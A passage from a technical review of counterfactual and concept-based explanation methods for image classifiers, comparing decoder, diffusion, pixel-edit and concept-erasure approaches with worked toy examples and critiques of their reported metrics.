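| Region swaps | 0.055 | 0.054 | 47.53 | 83.77 |
| C3LT | 0.072 | 0.116 | 22.83 | 62.31 |
| FCVE | 0.098 | 0.198 | 0.50 | 2.02 |

On both datasets, FCVE's images are by far the most realistic and also the furthest from the originals. This is consistent with a decoder that produces a typical member of the target class, but hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that FCVE makes only the minimum changes needed. Some of the distance may also be reconstruction error, which Khan and colleagues don't measure separately. The FID scores are hard to interpret because the researchers don't name the network used to extract the features.

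The paper gives no flip rate for FCVE. The classifier outputs the target class when it receives the edited features, but it may not do so for the picture decoded from them. Checking this requires passing the picture through the whole classifier. A decoded 9 could look convincing to a person while the classifier still labels it 7.

### The class boundary as a mirror

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, make this second pass part of the decoder's training. Their method, Mirror-CFE, also replaces the search for filters with geometry. Let z be the list of pooled activations, w the target class's weights minus the inferred class's weights, and b the difference between the two classes' constants. The target class's lead is then w·z + b. It is negative for the original image and zero on the boundary between the classes. The shortest way to the boundary runs along w,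 and the points on this line are

z_k = z − 2k(w·z + b)w / ‖w‖²

At k = 0 the activations are unchanged, at k = 0.5 they lie on the boundary, and at k = 1 they are reflected across it, so the target class leads by the same margin it originally trailed by.

In the toy network, w is (−0.8, 0, 0.2, 1.5) and B trails by 3.0. Moving to the boundary makes the smallest straight-line change found earlier, which lowers filter 1 and raises filters 3 and 4. At the mirror image these changes double, and B leads by 3.0. (The formula in the paper divides by ‖w‖ instead of ‖w‖², which is correct only if w has a length of 1. In the toy network, that version would overshoot and put B ahead by 2.1 at k = 0.5.)

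The activations of MI filters can only rise, whereas moving along this line also lowers some activations. If a filter favours the inferred class and its activation is already zero, the line can take it below zero. The network replaces negative values with zero, so no image can produce such a point, and a decoder can only approximate it.

Chowdhury and colleagues turn z_k back into feature maps by adding the same amount to every cell, and acknowledge that this is only the simplest solution. The decoder's training then combines several goals:

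- When the classifier receives the decoded image, its probabilities and pooled activations should match those at z_k.
- A second network, which learns to tell generated images from real ones, should fail to do so. A generator trained in this way is called a generative adversarial network, or GAN.
- The decoder should rebuild unedited images accurately.
- Distances between images should have roughly the same proportions as distances between their activations.

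Chowdhury and colleagues first tried a simpler penalty on distance from the original, but the decoder learned to produce adversarial examples, so they replaced the penalty with the last goal. The evidence that this goal helps is mixed. On Fashion-MNIST, removing the goal made almost no difference to images short of the full reflection.

The tests of the method used ResNet classifiers and images of digits, clothes, blood cells and faces, with pairs of similar classes such as 4 and 9. The classifiers put at least 99% of the generated digits, clothes and blood cells in the target class. For faces, where the task was to open or close the mouth, the figure was 94%. On the first three datasets, the classifiers' confidence differed from the intended confidence by less than 3 percentage points on average.

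They blurred each generated image and classified it again to detect adversarial examples, since blurring should destroy an invisible pattern. The table gives the share of blurred images that the classifier assigned to the target class. PGD is an ordinary adversarial attack.

| Method | Digits | Clothes | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 74% | 88% | 99% |
| C3LT | 79% | 87% | 99% |
| Mirror-CFE, first image past the boundary | 99% | 99% | 99% |
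| Mirror-CFE, full reflection | 99% | 96% | 98% |

Mirror-CFE does best on the blur test for digits and clothes, but the attack passes almost every time on blood cells. Chowdhury and colleagues describe their first blood-cell image past the boundary as adversarial, along with two of their three clothing examples. The blur test therefore fails to detect some of the images it is meant to detect. In those three cases, clear changes appeared only further along the line, so a person could not understand the smallest change that changed the class. In the digit examples, and for a T-shirt that gained a pullover's sleeves, the first image past the boundary already showed a meaningful change.

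The figures also show that scores from different papers are barely comparable. C3LT's FID on digits is 8.95 here and 22.83 in Khan and colleagues' table. The Contrastive Explanations Method has the smallest distance on digits in that table but one of the largest here, and a different pixel scale alone can't explain that.

The images along the line are useful for studying errors. The classifier had labelled a checked coat as a shirt, and the checks faded as the image moved towards "coat". Many shirts in the dataset are checked, so the checks are a plausible reason for the mistake. For a 4 misclassified as a 9, confidence in "4" rose sharply at about k = 0.8, when the top of the digit bent upwards.

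For larger images, the top-layer features lack the detail needed to generate the image. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore also pass the decoder features from earlier layers, and use heat maps for both classes to limit where these features may change. When they passed these features on unedited, the faces hardly changed and only 3% reached the target class. The realistic texture of the final faces thus comes largely from the original photograph, and the edit to the pooled activations accounts for only part of the generated image.

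### One step of a guided diffusion model

The other route begins with a generator that can already produce realistic images. Most recent methods use a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. Its training images are mixtures of a clean image x and random noise ε,

z_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t increases. When ᾱ_t is 0.64, for example, the mixture contains 0.8 times the image and 0.6 times the noise. The network learns to estimate the noise. To generate an image, it starts from noise and repeatedly draws a slightly cleaner version from a normal distribution with mean μ(z_t) and variance Σ(z_t).

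Guidance shifts the mean of that distribution:

z_{t−1} ~ N(μ(z_t) − Σ(z_t)∇L, Σ(z_t))

L is a loss that falls as the image moves towards the target class and rises as it moves away from the original, and ∇L is its gradient. Suppose the diffusion model's mean for one pixel is 0.40, the variance is 0.01 and the gradient is −5. Guidance changes the mean to 0.40 − 0.01 × (−5) = 0.45.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie introduced this approach to counterfactual explanation in 2022 with DiME. The method adds noise to the original image only up to step 60 of 200, to preserve the overall layout, and then removes the noise using the classifier as a guide.

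The classifier learned from clean images, so its gradient on a noisy one is unreliable. At every step, DiME therefore runs all the remaining denoising steps to get a clean image for the classifier. Over 60 steps, this takes roughly 60 + 59 + … + 1, or about 1,800 runs of the diffusion model.

### Three faster methods

Three methods from 2026 remove this inner loop. They come from overlapping teams at the Technical University of Denmark.

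Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, estimate the clean image in one step by solving the mixing formula for x:

x̂ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

where ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise. This shortcut alone works badly. On photographs of faces from the CelebA collection, with "smiling" or "not smiling" as the target, only 55.2% of the images changed class and FID rose to 95.76. Making the guidance eight times as strong changed the class of every image and lowered FID to 15.94, but it left visible artefacts. Guo and colleagues then restricted the edit to the pixels with the largest classifier gradients, about 5% of the image before a small widening, and recomputed this mask at every step. FID fell to 0.71.

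*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mixes the image with a fixed amount of noise, 40%, and adjusts this one noisy image for up to 15 rounds instead of removing the noise gradually. After each round, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones in one step produces a picture for the classifier. The process stops when the target class reaches a probability of 85%. A mask that only grows from round to round keeps earlier edits from being undone.

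CLEAR, which Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) present in *CLEAR*, works on a compressed version of the image. Its generator predicts a velocity v, the direction in which the compressed image should move to become clean. The classifier's gradient gives a second direction, u, which raises the score of the target class. If the two point more than 90 degrees apart, CLEAR splits u into a part at right angles to v and a part directly against it, and weakens only the opposing part. The fraction it removes is

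β = −cos(u, v) / 0.5

with a maximum of 1. A cosine of −0.1, which means a slight conflict, removes 20% of the opposing part.

All three papers use the smile task on CelebA-HQ, a set of larger face photographs. "Face similarity" in the table is the similarity between the original and edited faces, as measured by a face-recognition network.

| Method | Reached target class | FID | sFID | Face similarity |
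|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 18.1 | 27.7 | 0.67 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 2.51 | 18.1 | 0.94 |
| FiRe | 99.9% | 1.98 | 17.9 | 0.93 |
| CLEAR | 99.6% | 2.18 | 17.4 | 0.94 |

The improvement in FID looks dramatic, but the three newer methods copy most of each original photograph unchanged. Guo and colleagues warn that large unmodified areas can bias FID. The split version, sFID, reduces this bias by comparing counterfactuals made from one half of the photographs with real photographs from the other half. On that measure the gain over DiME is smaller, and the three newer methods are nearly tied. (Two halves of a set of real photographs would not score zero either, so part of each sFID score has nothing to do with the edits.)

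The methods also work on images other than faces. MaskDiME switched the decisions of driving classifiers between "forward" and "slow down" in every test image, sometimes by recolouring a traffic light. On three pairs of similar ImageNet classes, such as cougar and cheetah, MaskDiME and CLEAR both reached the target class at least 99.7% of the time, whereas DiME never did. FiRe removed pacemakers from chest X-rays so that the classifier no longer detected them, with a 100% success rate.

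MaskDiME is over 30 times as fast as DiME. Compared with MaskDiME, CLEAR is 2.5 times as fast and FiRe about 3 times as fast. FiRe takes 6.37 minutes for 1,000 CelebA images, but it first needs a new generator for each dataset, whereas MaskDiME and CLEAR use existing ones. Training the CelebA generator took 20.4 hours on four graphics processors. Since FiRe saves about 13 minutes per 1,000 images over MaskDiME, it would have to explain nearly 100,000 images to make up for that training time.

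### How much comes from the generator

A high flip rate shows that the whole edit was enough to change the class, but not that the classifier relies on every visible part of the edit. If a face gains both a smile and narrower eyes, the narrower eyes may have helped change the decision, or the generator may have added them only because they usually occur with smiles in its training photographs.

The FiRe experiments give a rough idea of how much of an edit comes from the generator. Zeng and colleagues varied the fixed noise level while explaining the same classifier. With 40% noise, 99.9% of the images reached the target class, and the edits changed an average of 1.22 facial attributes. Raising the noise to 80% left the flip rate unchanged but increased the average to 2.20 attributes and FID from 1.98 to 12.6. More noise erases more of the original image, so the generator has to fill in more.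 The extra changes were not needed to flip the classifier's decision, since almost every image had reached the target class at 40% noise.

In the CLEAR experiments, Zeng and colleagues found that the classifier's direction often conflicted with the generator's on all the tasks. Conflicts became more frequent towards the end of generation, although they generally became weaker. Keeping the opposing part of the guidance in full gave a flip rate of 99.7% and changed 2.16 attributes on average. Removing it lowered the flip rate to 95.6% and the average number of changed attributes to 1.63. CLEAR's compromise kept between 83% and 89% of the opposing part, which gave a flip rate of 99.6% and changed 1.30 attributes.

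Reducing the classifier's influence thus improves the images, but reducing it too much makes fewer of them valid. Any reduction also suppresses some information about the classifier. If the classifier responds to something that real faces don't show, its gradient will point away from realistic images, and a method that reduces this conflict between the gradient and realism will tend to hide the response.

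The balance also depends on settings that people choose. Guo and colleagues set the strength of MaskDiME's guidance by looking at example pictures, settling on 8 for CelebA, 14 for street scenes and 6.5 for ImageNet. Researchers who judge such pictures differently could therefore get different explanations of the same decision. Running the generator on each image without guidance, and subtracting whatever changed, would separate the generator's contribution more directly.

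### Medical counterfactuals without a generator

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, avoid the problem by leaving the generator out. They object that a generator explains one black box with another. Their method builds on the sufficient and complete pixel sets of Kelly and Chockler. To turn a scan that the classifier considers healthy into one it considers diseased, it takes these steps:

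1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier considers diseased, and look up the pixel set that explains that decision.
2. List the brightness values in the set, and locate the set's centre.
3. Place a small rectangle at the same position in the healthy scan, and move each pixel inside it one step towards the nearest value on the list.
4. Repeat until the class changes or the scan has moved too far from the original. If it has moved too far, try a larger rectangle.
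5. Smooth the outline of the changed area.

A clinician can also choose the position, to test whether changing one particular structure would alter the diagnosis. In one example, the classifier had missed a real tumour, and a small change to the scan changed its output to "tumour".

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. They counted a counterfactual as successful only if it changed the class and stayed within a set distance of the original. Using complete sets, the method succeeded for 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and for 67% of the skin lesions within 0.48. It did better than a GAN and a diffusion model at small distances, but on skin lesions both succeeded more often than it did at larger distances.

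The GAN's results were especially poor on brain scans. Most of its images changed the class, but the pixel distance between each image and its original was larger than the distance between 99% of pairs of different scans. Its images also resembled one another more than the original scans did, which suggests that it had learned one general picture of disease and applied it to every scan.

Removing the generator doesn't make every edit meaningful. The pixel set was sufficient with each value in its original position, but the method keeps only the values. A bright rectangle may change the classifier's answer because it resembles a tumour or just because it is bright. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they think an edit that looks nothing like disease but produces the answer "disease" exposes a fault in the classifier, which a realistic edit could have hidden. Exposing such faults is a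 reasonable aim for someone auditing a model, but less so for a doctor who wants to know what a tumour would have looked like.

### Whether the images help people

The flip rates and distances above don't measure how people respond to the images. Kelly and colleagues left it to future work to test whether clinicians find their counterfactuals useful. Two controlled studies from 2022 tested earlier kinds of generated counterfactuals on people.

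In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues explained a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays to people without medical training. Participants who saw counterfactual X-rays understood the classifier better than those who saw heat maps from LIME or LRP, another attribution method, and reported more satisfaction and trust. The study measured understanding partly by asking participants to predict the classifier's decisions. Kelly and colleagues later ran the same GAN on brain scans and skin lesions, where its images strayed far from the originals. The two studies used different data, so their results don't contradict each other, but greater trust is an advantage only if the images are faithful.

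In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Models?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues trained a classifier on artificial pictures of simple block-built animals and controlled which attributes it relied on. They then asked 240 people to identify those attributes. Some saw counterfactuals, and others saw only ordinary example pictures arranged by the classifier's score. The counterfactuals helped people identify some attributes more accurately, but overall the counterfactuals worked about as well as the examples, which need no generator.

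## Using concepts in place of single filters

Viewers have to decide for themselves what to call the change in a generated picture or the feature that an edited filter detects. Tariq and colleagues described one of their MI filters as a detector of bluish wings after looking at the photographs that activate it most. That description explains a decision only if the filter responds to nothing else. Several newer methods replace filters with concepts, which are properties a person can recognise, such as "wheels" or "harbour". They usually represent a concept as a direction, a list of weights with one entry per filter, so that one concept can draw on many filters.

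### Whether one filter stands for one thing

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, labelled filters by measuring how well the area where a filter responds strongly overlaps with image areas already marked as showing a particular colour, material, part or object. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If a marked head covers 100 pixels and the filter's area covers 80, with 40 in common, the score is 40/140, or 29%. Single filters matched concepts better than random mixtures of filters that carry the same information, so training gives individual filters some meaning that random mixtures lack.

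How much meaning single filters carry is less clear. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even the best examples for this method scored no more than 30%. In ResNet, supposedly the most interpretable network, only a small fraction of filters scored above 4% for any concept. Two 100-pixel areas that share just 8 pixels would score above 4%. A match also shows only where a filter responds, not whether the classifier uses the response.

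*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) directly tested how a scene classifier uses its filters by setting filters in the top convolutional layer to zero and measuring accuracy on each of 365 classes. For "ski resort", this identified the four filters whose removal reduced accuracy the most. Removing the 492 least important filters cut accuracy over all classes to 2.1%, compared with 0.27% for guessing. A network that recognised about eight classes perfectly and failed on all the others would have about the same accuracy. The paper concluded that each filter matters to a specific set of classes. This is good evidence that filters have particular roles, but a filter that matters to several classes need not represent one concept.

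Some filters, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. They are easy to overlook because papers tend to print the tidiest examples. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) hand-picked three of eight image patches to illustrate each filter, and they acknowledge that this may make the filters look more uniform than they are.

A concept can also be spread over many filters. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, silencing whole groups of similarly tuned units, such as those selective for faces, caused predictable failures of recognition wherever in the network the units were. ("Contrastive" here refers to a way of training networks.)

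Even if every filter had one clear meaning, explanations made of filters could be long. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* treats each of the 512 filters in a late convolutional layer of VGG16 as one concept. Given an image of a teapot, the method finds the most similar image of a vase and lists the filters that are relevant to one image but not to the other. The median list had about 17 entries among the filters that account for the top quarter of the relevance, and about 100 among those that account for the bottom quarter.

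### Finding and erasing named concepts

Canizales and colleagues start from words instead of filters. They use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which turns both into lists of numbers in a shared space. To find a concept's direction in that space without labeling any images, they put the word into dozens of caption templates, such as "a photo of a …", and average CLIP's outputs.

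The classifier's internal features differ from CLIP's, so one fitted linear map converts features from the classifier's last hidden layer to CLIP's space, and another converts them back. A concept's strength in an image is the cosine of the angle between the mapped features and the concept's direction. It is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

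To erase a concept is to bring its strength to zero. One could subtract the part of the features that lies along the concept's direction, but concepts overlap. Suppose "wheels" has the direction (1, 0), "road" has (0.6, 0.8) and the image's features are (2, 1). Multiplying matching entries and adding gives a score of 2 for each concept. Subtracting the wheels leaves (0, 1), which also cuts the score for "road" to 0.8. Canizales and colleagues' own procedure, Ortho, finds the nearest point at which "wheels" scores 0 and "road" still scores 2, which is (0, 2.5). In general, it computes

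r = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t)

where z holds the original features, the columns of C are the concept directions, t lists the desired scores, and G⁺ is the generalised inverse of CᵀC.

They also tried two existing procedures for erasing a concept, SpLiCE and LEACE. SpLiCE rebuilds the features as a mixture of a few concepts and leaves out the one to be erased. LEACE uses examples with and without the concept to find a small change to the features after which no linear classifier can detect the concept. They didn't use SpLiCE with VGG19 because rebuilding that network's features often changed the prediction before any concept had been erased.

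Unlike switching off a filter, erasing a concept can raise its strength, because strengths can be negative. If an image has a strength of −0.2 for "countryside", erasing the concept raises the strength to zero. Erasing concepts can therefore reveal some of what an image lacks, although it can never raise a strength above zero.

### Searching for the smallest sets of concepts

The definitions of abductive and contrastive sets carry over, with concepts as the features and erasure as the only permitted change. A vocabulary of 300 concepts has 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, so Canizales and colleagues use three limited searches:

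- The first search tries every single concept and then every pair.
- The second proposes a set that shares a member with every contrastive set found so far, and erases all the other concepts. If the class stays the same, the proposed set is sufficient. If the class changes, the erased concepts form a contrastive set. Either way, the search then drops concepts one at a time for as long as the set still works, and makes a new proposal.
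- The third takes the sets found for each image and tries them on other images that the network treated in the same way, such as all the trucks it misclassified.

All three assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. Canizales and colleagues tested this by starting from sufficient sets and restoring up to ten random concepts, one after another. For lakes that VGG19 misclassified as pasture, the prediction held 99% of the time. For rivers that ResNet18 misclassified as crops, it held only 53% of the time, and most of the other results were between 65% and 88%. Many of the sets reported as sufficient therefore preserve the prediction when all other concepts are erased, but may not when some of those concepts are restored.

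The case for the contrastive sets is stronger. If erasing only part of a minimal contrastive set changed the class, that part would be a smaller contrastive set, and the original wouldn't be minimal. Canizales and colleagues use this argument to prove that the simplified definition needs no assumption about restoring concepts. But the proof doesn't cover the shortcut of dropping concepts one at a time. Without the assumption, erasing a set can stop changing the class when either of two concepts is dropped from the set, but change it again when both are dropped, so the second search may stop too early.

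### What the concept sets contained

The tests covered CLIP itself, used as a classifier, and two versions each of ResNet18 and VGG19. The images came from ten ImageNet classes and a collection of satellite photographs. Most images had many explanations. For cars that ResNet18 recognised, one combination of search and erasure found an average of 1,602 contrastive sets per image.

A few sets recurred often, however. For each of the four groups of images in the main results, at least one erasure procedure produced five or fewer sets that together covered every image in the group. Sets of one or two concepts applied to more images than larger sets. "Harbour" alone was enough for some images of ships, and "forest" for some images of deer, which suggests the network relied partly on the background.

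"Every image" here means every image whose class changed when the whole vocabulary was erased. Canizales and colleagues had already excluded the others, because no set of these concepts could explain them. The share of excluded images depends on the vocabulary. To build it, they began with about 13,000 common caption words, reduced them to 1,500 by removing near-duplicates and words without a clear meaning, and kept the 150 to 300 with the strongest average response. With 150 concepts, erasing everything changed CLIP's prediction for at least 75% of the images from the ImageNet classes, so up to a quarter might have had no explanation in that vocabulary.

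Some of the most common sets were strange. CLIP's sets for fields of annual crops included "fairy" and "coal", and one set for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". Canizales and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge which concepts were relevant, and they treat irrelevant ones as signs of faulty reasoning by the classifier. But irrelevant concepts might also appear because the vocabulary lacks the right word and the search has to use another. For example, "sausage" may stand in for some long, rounded shape.

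The maps to and from CLIP are another possible source of error. VGG19 had the least plausible explanations and the worst map. Sending its features to CLIP's space and back, with nothing erased, lowered one concept's score from 0.99 to 0.44 and raised another's from 0.00 to 0.33. For ResNet18, the same two scores changed from 0.77 to 0.65 and from 0.11 to 0.18. Canizales and colleagues suspect the map rather than the network. Compared with MC filters, their method gives explanations in words and finds many alternative sets, but its results depend on a chosen vocabulary, two fitted maps and a second large model.

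### Dividing a lead between concepts

A vocabulary isn't the only source of concepts. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, extract them from the classifier's own activations and then divide the lead of one class over another among them. They collect the activations for many images of a class in a table A, with one row per image or crop, and look for two smaller tables such that

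A ≈ U Wᵀ

with no negative entries in either. Each column of W is a concept, a fixed combination of filters, and each row of U gives the strength of every concept in one image. They use ten concepts per class.

Let M(u) be the logit of the inferred class P minus the logit of the foil Q, computed from activations rebuilt with concept strengths u. The contrastive importance of concept i is

CCI_i = uᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂M(αu)/∂uᵢ dα

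As α rises from 0 to 1, the strengths of all the concepts grow together from zero to their actual values. The integral is the average sensitivity of the lead to concept i along the way, and multiplying it by uᵢ gives the concept's share of the lead. The share is positive if the concept supports P over Q and negative if it supports Q over P.

In the toy network, the activations (4, 3, 1, 0) can be split into two concepts. The logits are weighted sums, so the sensitivity is constant and the integral reduces to multiplication.

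| Concept | Filters 1 to 4 | Strength | Adds to A | Adds to B | Share of A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Second | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

The shares add up to A's lead of 3.0. But the same activations also split into (4, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 0), each with a strength of 1, and in that case the first concept accounts for the whole lead. Fitting many images at once rules out some splits, but the explanation still depends on the factorisation and the number of concepts.

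Visser and colleagues tested the method on ResNet50 and ImageNet. One concept that was important for "beagle" in general contributed little to "beagle rather than English foxhound", because it raised the logits of both classes. Another concept from the beagle set favoured the foxhound, although an ordinary importance score would have counted it as evidence for "beagle". When the foil was a Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with a beagle less often, more of the concepts clearly favoured the beagle.

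They also removed the two highest-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes, which changed the lead more than removing random concepts did. The contrastive ranking also outperformed the ordinary one, especially for concepts that favoured the foil. But if only pooling and a weighted sum follow the chosen layer, removing a single concept with a positive share must lower the lead, and removing one with a negative share must raise it. The test is therefore better evidence that the arithmetic is correct than that the concepts are meaningful. Visser and colleagues also advise caution about the exact size of the shares, because the rebuilt activations are approximate.

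The method can show that a recognisable pattern, spread over several filters, supports both classes, which a list of filters would obscure. But it still doesn't show which features the image lacks. A concept with a strength of zero has a share of zero, and the concepts come from images of the inferred class, so a feature found only in the foil may not be among them.

### Neurons that respond when something is absent

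A filter's strong response can mean that something is missing from the image. Hesse and colleagues define an encoded absence as a concept whose presence lowers a neuron's activation, and they treat each filter in a convolutional layer as a neuron. A filter can encode an absence if it has a positive weight on one pattern and a negative weight on another, so that it responds most when the first is present and the second is not. For example, a filter that helps a network recognise an Irish setter might respond to a setter's snout and be suppressed by a spaniel's.

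Ordinary attribution misses the second half because the suppressing pattern isn't in the image being explained. Looking at the images that activate a filter most has the same problem, since they tend not to contain the pattern either. Hesse and colleagues therefore look for the patches that lower a filter's activation most. They also compute attributions for a class on images of other classes, where a suppressing pattern shows up as a negative value.

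To measure the effect, for each filter they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into one corner of each. The table gives the average activation over all filters in the last convolutional layer.

| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The suppressing patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 filters in VGG19 and on 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50. In the examples Hesse and colleagues examined, a filter important for one class was often suppressed by patterns from a similar class. For instance, a filter for border collies was suppressed by features of the Leonberger, another dog breed.

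However, this definition is broad. The edge filter described at the start has negative weights on its left side, so a bright left side lowers its response, and by this definition it encodes the absence of brightness there. Most filters probably have some pattern that suppresses them. The measured activations also include negative values, which VGG19 replaces with zero before passing them on. If a filter's four cells hold 8, 4, 0 and 0, and a patch lowers the last to −8, the average falls from 3 to 1, but it returns to 3 once the −8 is replaced with zero. The table may therefore overstate how much the patches change what later layers receive.

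Predictions are a better guide to whether suppression matters. Pasting eight suppressing patches around the edge of an image changed ResNet-50's prediction in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. Most of these changes probably came from new evidence for other classes, since the patches showed parts of other objects. When Hesse and colleagues allowed the patches only to lower activations, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%. Suppression alone has a real but much smaller effect, though they chose the patches to suppress just one filter per image.

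An experiment with skin lesions shows why the effect can matter in practice. Every benign lesion in the training images had a colourful patch next to it, and no malignant lesion did. A standard correction trained the network not to use the patch as evidence for "benign". But when the patches were moved to the malignant lesions, the network classified only 17% of them correctly, because it still used the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Extending the correction to the malignant class raised this to 43%.

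Encoded absence makes MI filters, whose activations the method can only raise, harder to interpret. Suppose filter 4 in the toy network responds with 3 to a dark wing and −3 to a red spot, so that an image with both gives 0. The MI edit raises filter 4 by just over 2, which a reader would naturally take to mean that the image lacks the filter's feature, even though the dark wing is already there. If nothing else changed, painting out the red spot would raise filter 4 to 3 and change the class to B. Raising an activation can therefore correspond to removing something from the picture. The photographs that activate the filter most would not show this, because they would contain dark wings without red spots.

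Region swaps have a related ambiguity because each swap removes one thing and adds another. Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to detect whether an image contained a green pixel. Goyal and colleagues' swap method correctly selected that pixel, but it couldn't show whether the network used the pixel's presence as evidence for one class, its absence as evidence for the other, or both.

### Changing one feature and rebuilding the image

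Strongly activating images can also fail to separate two features that usually occur together, such as a colour and a texture in the same plumage. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, address this by changing one feature and looking at the result. Their features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's activations as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number has its own direction in the original activations. To change feature k in one small square of the image, they compute

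h′ = h + (γ − 1) z_k w_k

where h holds the square's original activations, z_k is the strength of the feature, w_k is its direction and γ is a factor they choose. With γ at 1 nothing changes, at 0 the feature disappears, and at 2 it doubles. Adding only the difference keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction errors out of the edit. A separate decoder then turns the altered activations into a picture.

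To test whether the pictures help, they gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The results below are for DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model.

| Evidence about the feature | CUB birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 59.0% | 74.1% |
| Strongly activating images | 64.3% | 74.7% |
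| Strongly activating images and edited pictures | 65.4% | 71.4% |
| Strongly and weakly activating images | 70.3% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 71.4% | 76.2% |

The edited pictures improved the answers by about one percentage point for birds and made them worse for ImageNet. Showing images that barely activate the feature helped much more, and these need no decoder. The edited pictures might help people more than they help a language model, but this test doesn't show that.

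Sparse features don't require a fixed vocabulary, and editing one produces a picture of what the change does, which a single filter's activation can't provide. But the explanation depends on which features the autoencoder learns and on a decoder that may add details of its own. Gu and colleagues worked with vision transformers, so their results may not carry over to convolutional classifiers.

### Switching concepts while generating

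Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, build a concept bottleneck into a diffusion model. A concept bottleneck is a layer that makes a network predict concepts chosen by people and base its output on those predictions. With their method, C-VCE, a user can switch a concept on or off while the model removes noise from the image, and a mask confines the changes to the most relevant regions. They report that, on CelebA, C-VCE changed the predicted class at least as often as methods with a separate classifier for noisy images, and that its images stayed closer to the originals.

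Users can choose a change by name, whereas with filter edits they have to work out afterwards what a filter means. But someone must choose the concepts in advance and label training images with them, and users cannot change a concept that is not on the list. C-VCE also explains a different classifier from the other methods, because its classifier is part of the generator. The pictures show how that combined model connects concepts with classes, and an existing convolutional network might connect them differently.

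## How editing filters differs from editing pixels

Of the methods described so far, pixel edits intervene earliest, by changing the classifier's input, and the filter edits of Tariq and colleagues intervene latest, by changing the pooled activations just before the last weighted sum. The two have little in common except that both can change the same VGG16 network's prediction from "blackbird" to "cowbird".

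| | Pixel edit | Filter edit after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values | 512 pooled activations |
| Access needed | The classifier's output and, for some methods, its gradients | The activations and the last layer's weights |
| Cost of one trial | A pass through the whole network | One weighted sum per class |
| What "small" measures | Changes in brightness, on one scale for all pixels | Changes in activation, on a different scale for each filter |
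| Position | Kept | Lost |
| What a person sees | An altered or masked picture | Filter numbers, with photographs that activate those filters |
| Part of the network tested | Every layer | The last layer |
| Whether an image can produce the edited state | Always, though the image may look unnatural | Not always |

Region swaps fall in between, because they edit the feature maps before pooling and so keep position.

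Tariq and colleagues object that pixel methods have to search a very large space. Their own space is smaller mainly because of pooling. VGG16's top feature maps hold 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 values, not far short of the number in the image, and pooling reduces them to 512. The larger saving is in the computation each trial needs. VGG16's convolutional layers perform about 15 billion multiplications per image, while a last layer for 200 classes performs 512 × 200 = 102,400. After one ordinary pass to get the activations, testing a pixel edit therefore takes about 150,000 times as much arithmetic as testing a filter edit. The saving shrinks for filters in earlier layers and almost disappears in the first, because every layer after the edit has to run again.

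Pixel methods also avoid searching most of their space by working with segments or, as Kelly and Chockler do, with ranked pixels. Tariq and colleagues' method has to train each explanation layer for 200 passes through the data before it can explain anything.

All pixels share a scale, but the scale of a filter's activation is arbitrary, so which filter edit is smallest can change even when the classifier's behaviour doesn't. Suppose we multiply the weights inside filter 4 of the toy network by ten, so that it responds ten times as strongly to everything, and divide its weights for the two classes by ten. Every image still gets exactly the same logits. But changing the class by raising filter 4 now takes an addition of 20 instead of 2, while raising filter 3 still takes 15, so the smallest addition is now to filter 3. The MI loss adds up the raw amounts, so it depends on these scales. Dividing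 each filter's change by how much that filter typically varies, as Wachter and colleagues do for income and exam scores, would remove this dependence.

### Which part of the network each edit tests

A pixel edit runs through every layer, so the new class reflects how the whole network processes the altered picture. An edit after pooling runs only through the last layer, so it shows how that layer weighs the activations but not how earlier layers produced them. In Tariq and colleagues' network, the last layer has 102,400 weights, compared with about 14.7 million in the convolutional layers, so the edit tests less than 1% of the network's weights.

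Raising the MI filters was enough to correct the class of the blackbird mistaken for a warbler. The last layer therefore gave those filters suitable weights, and the fault lay at least partly in the layer's input. Only repainting the bird's orange spot could show that a redder spot would correct the mistake.

Editing pixels has the opposite weakness. If a painted feature leaves the predicted class unchanged, the filters may not have responded to it, or the last layer may have given their response too little weight, and the output doesn't show which.

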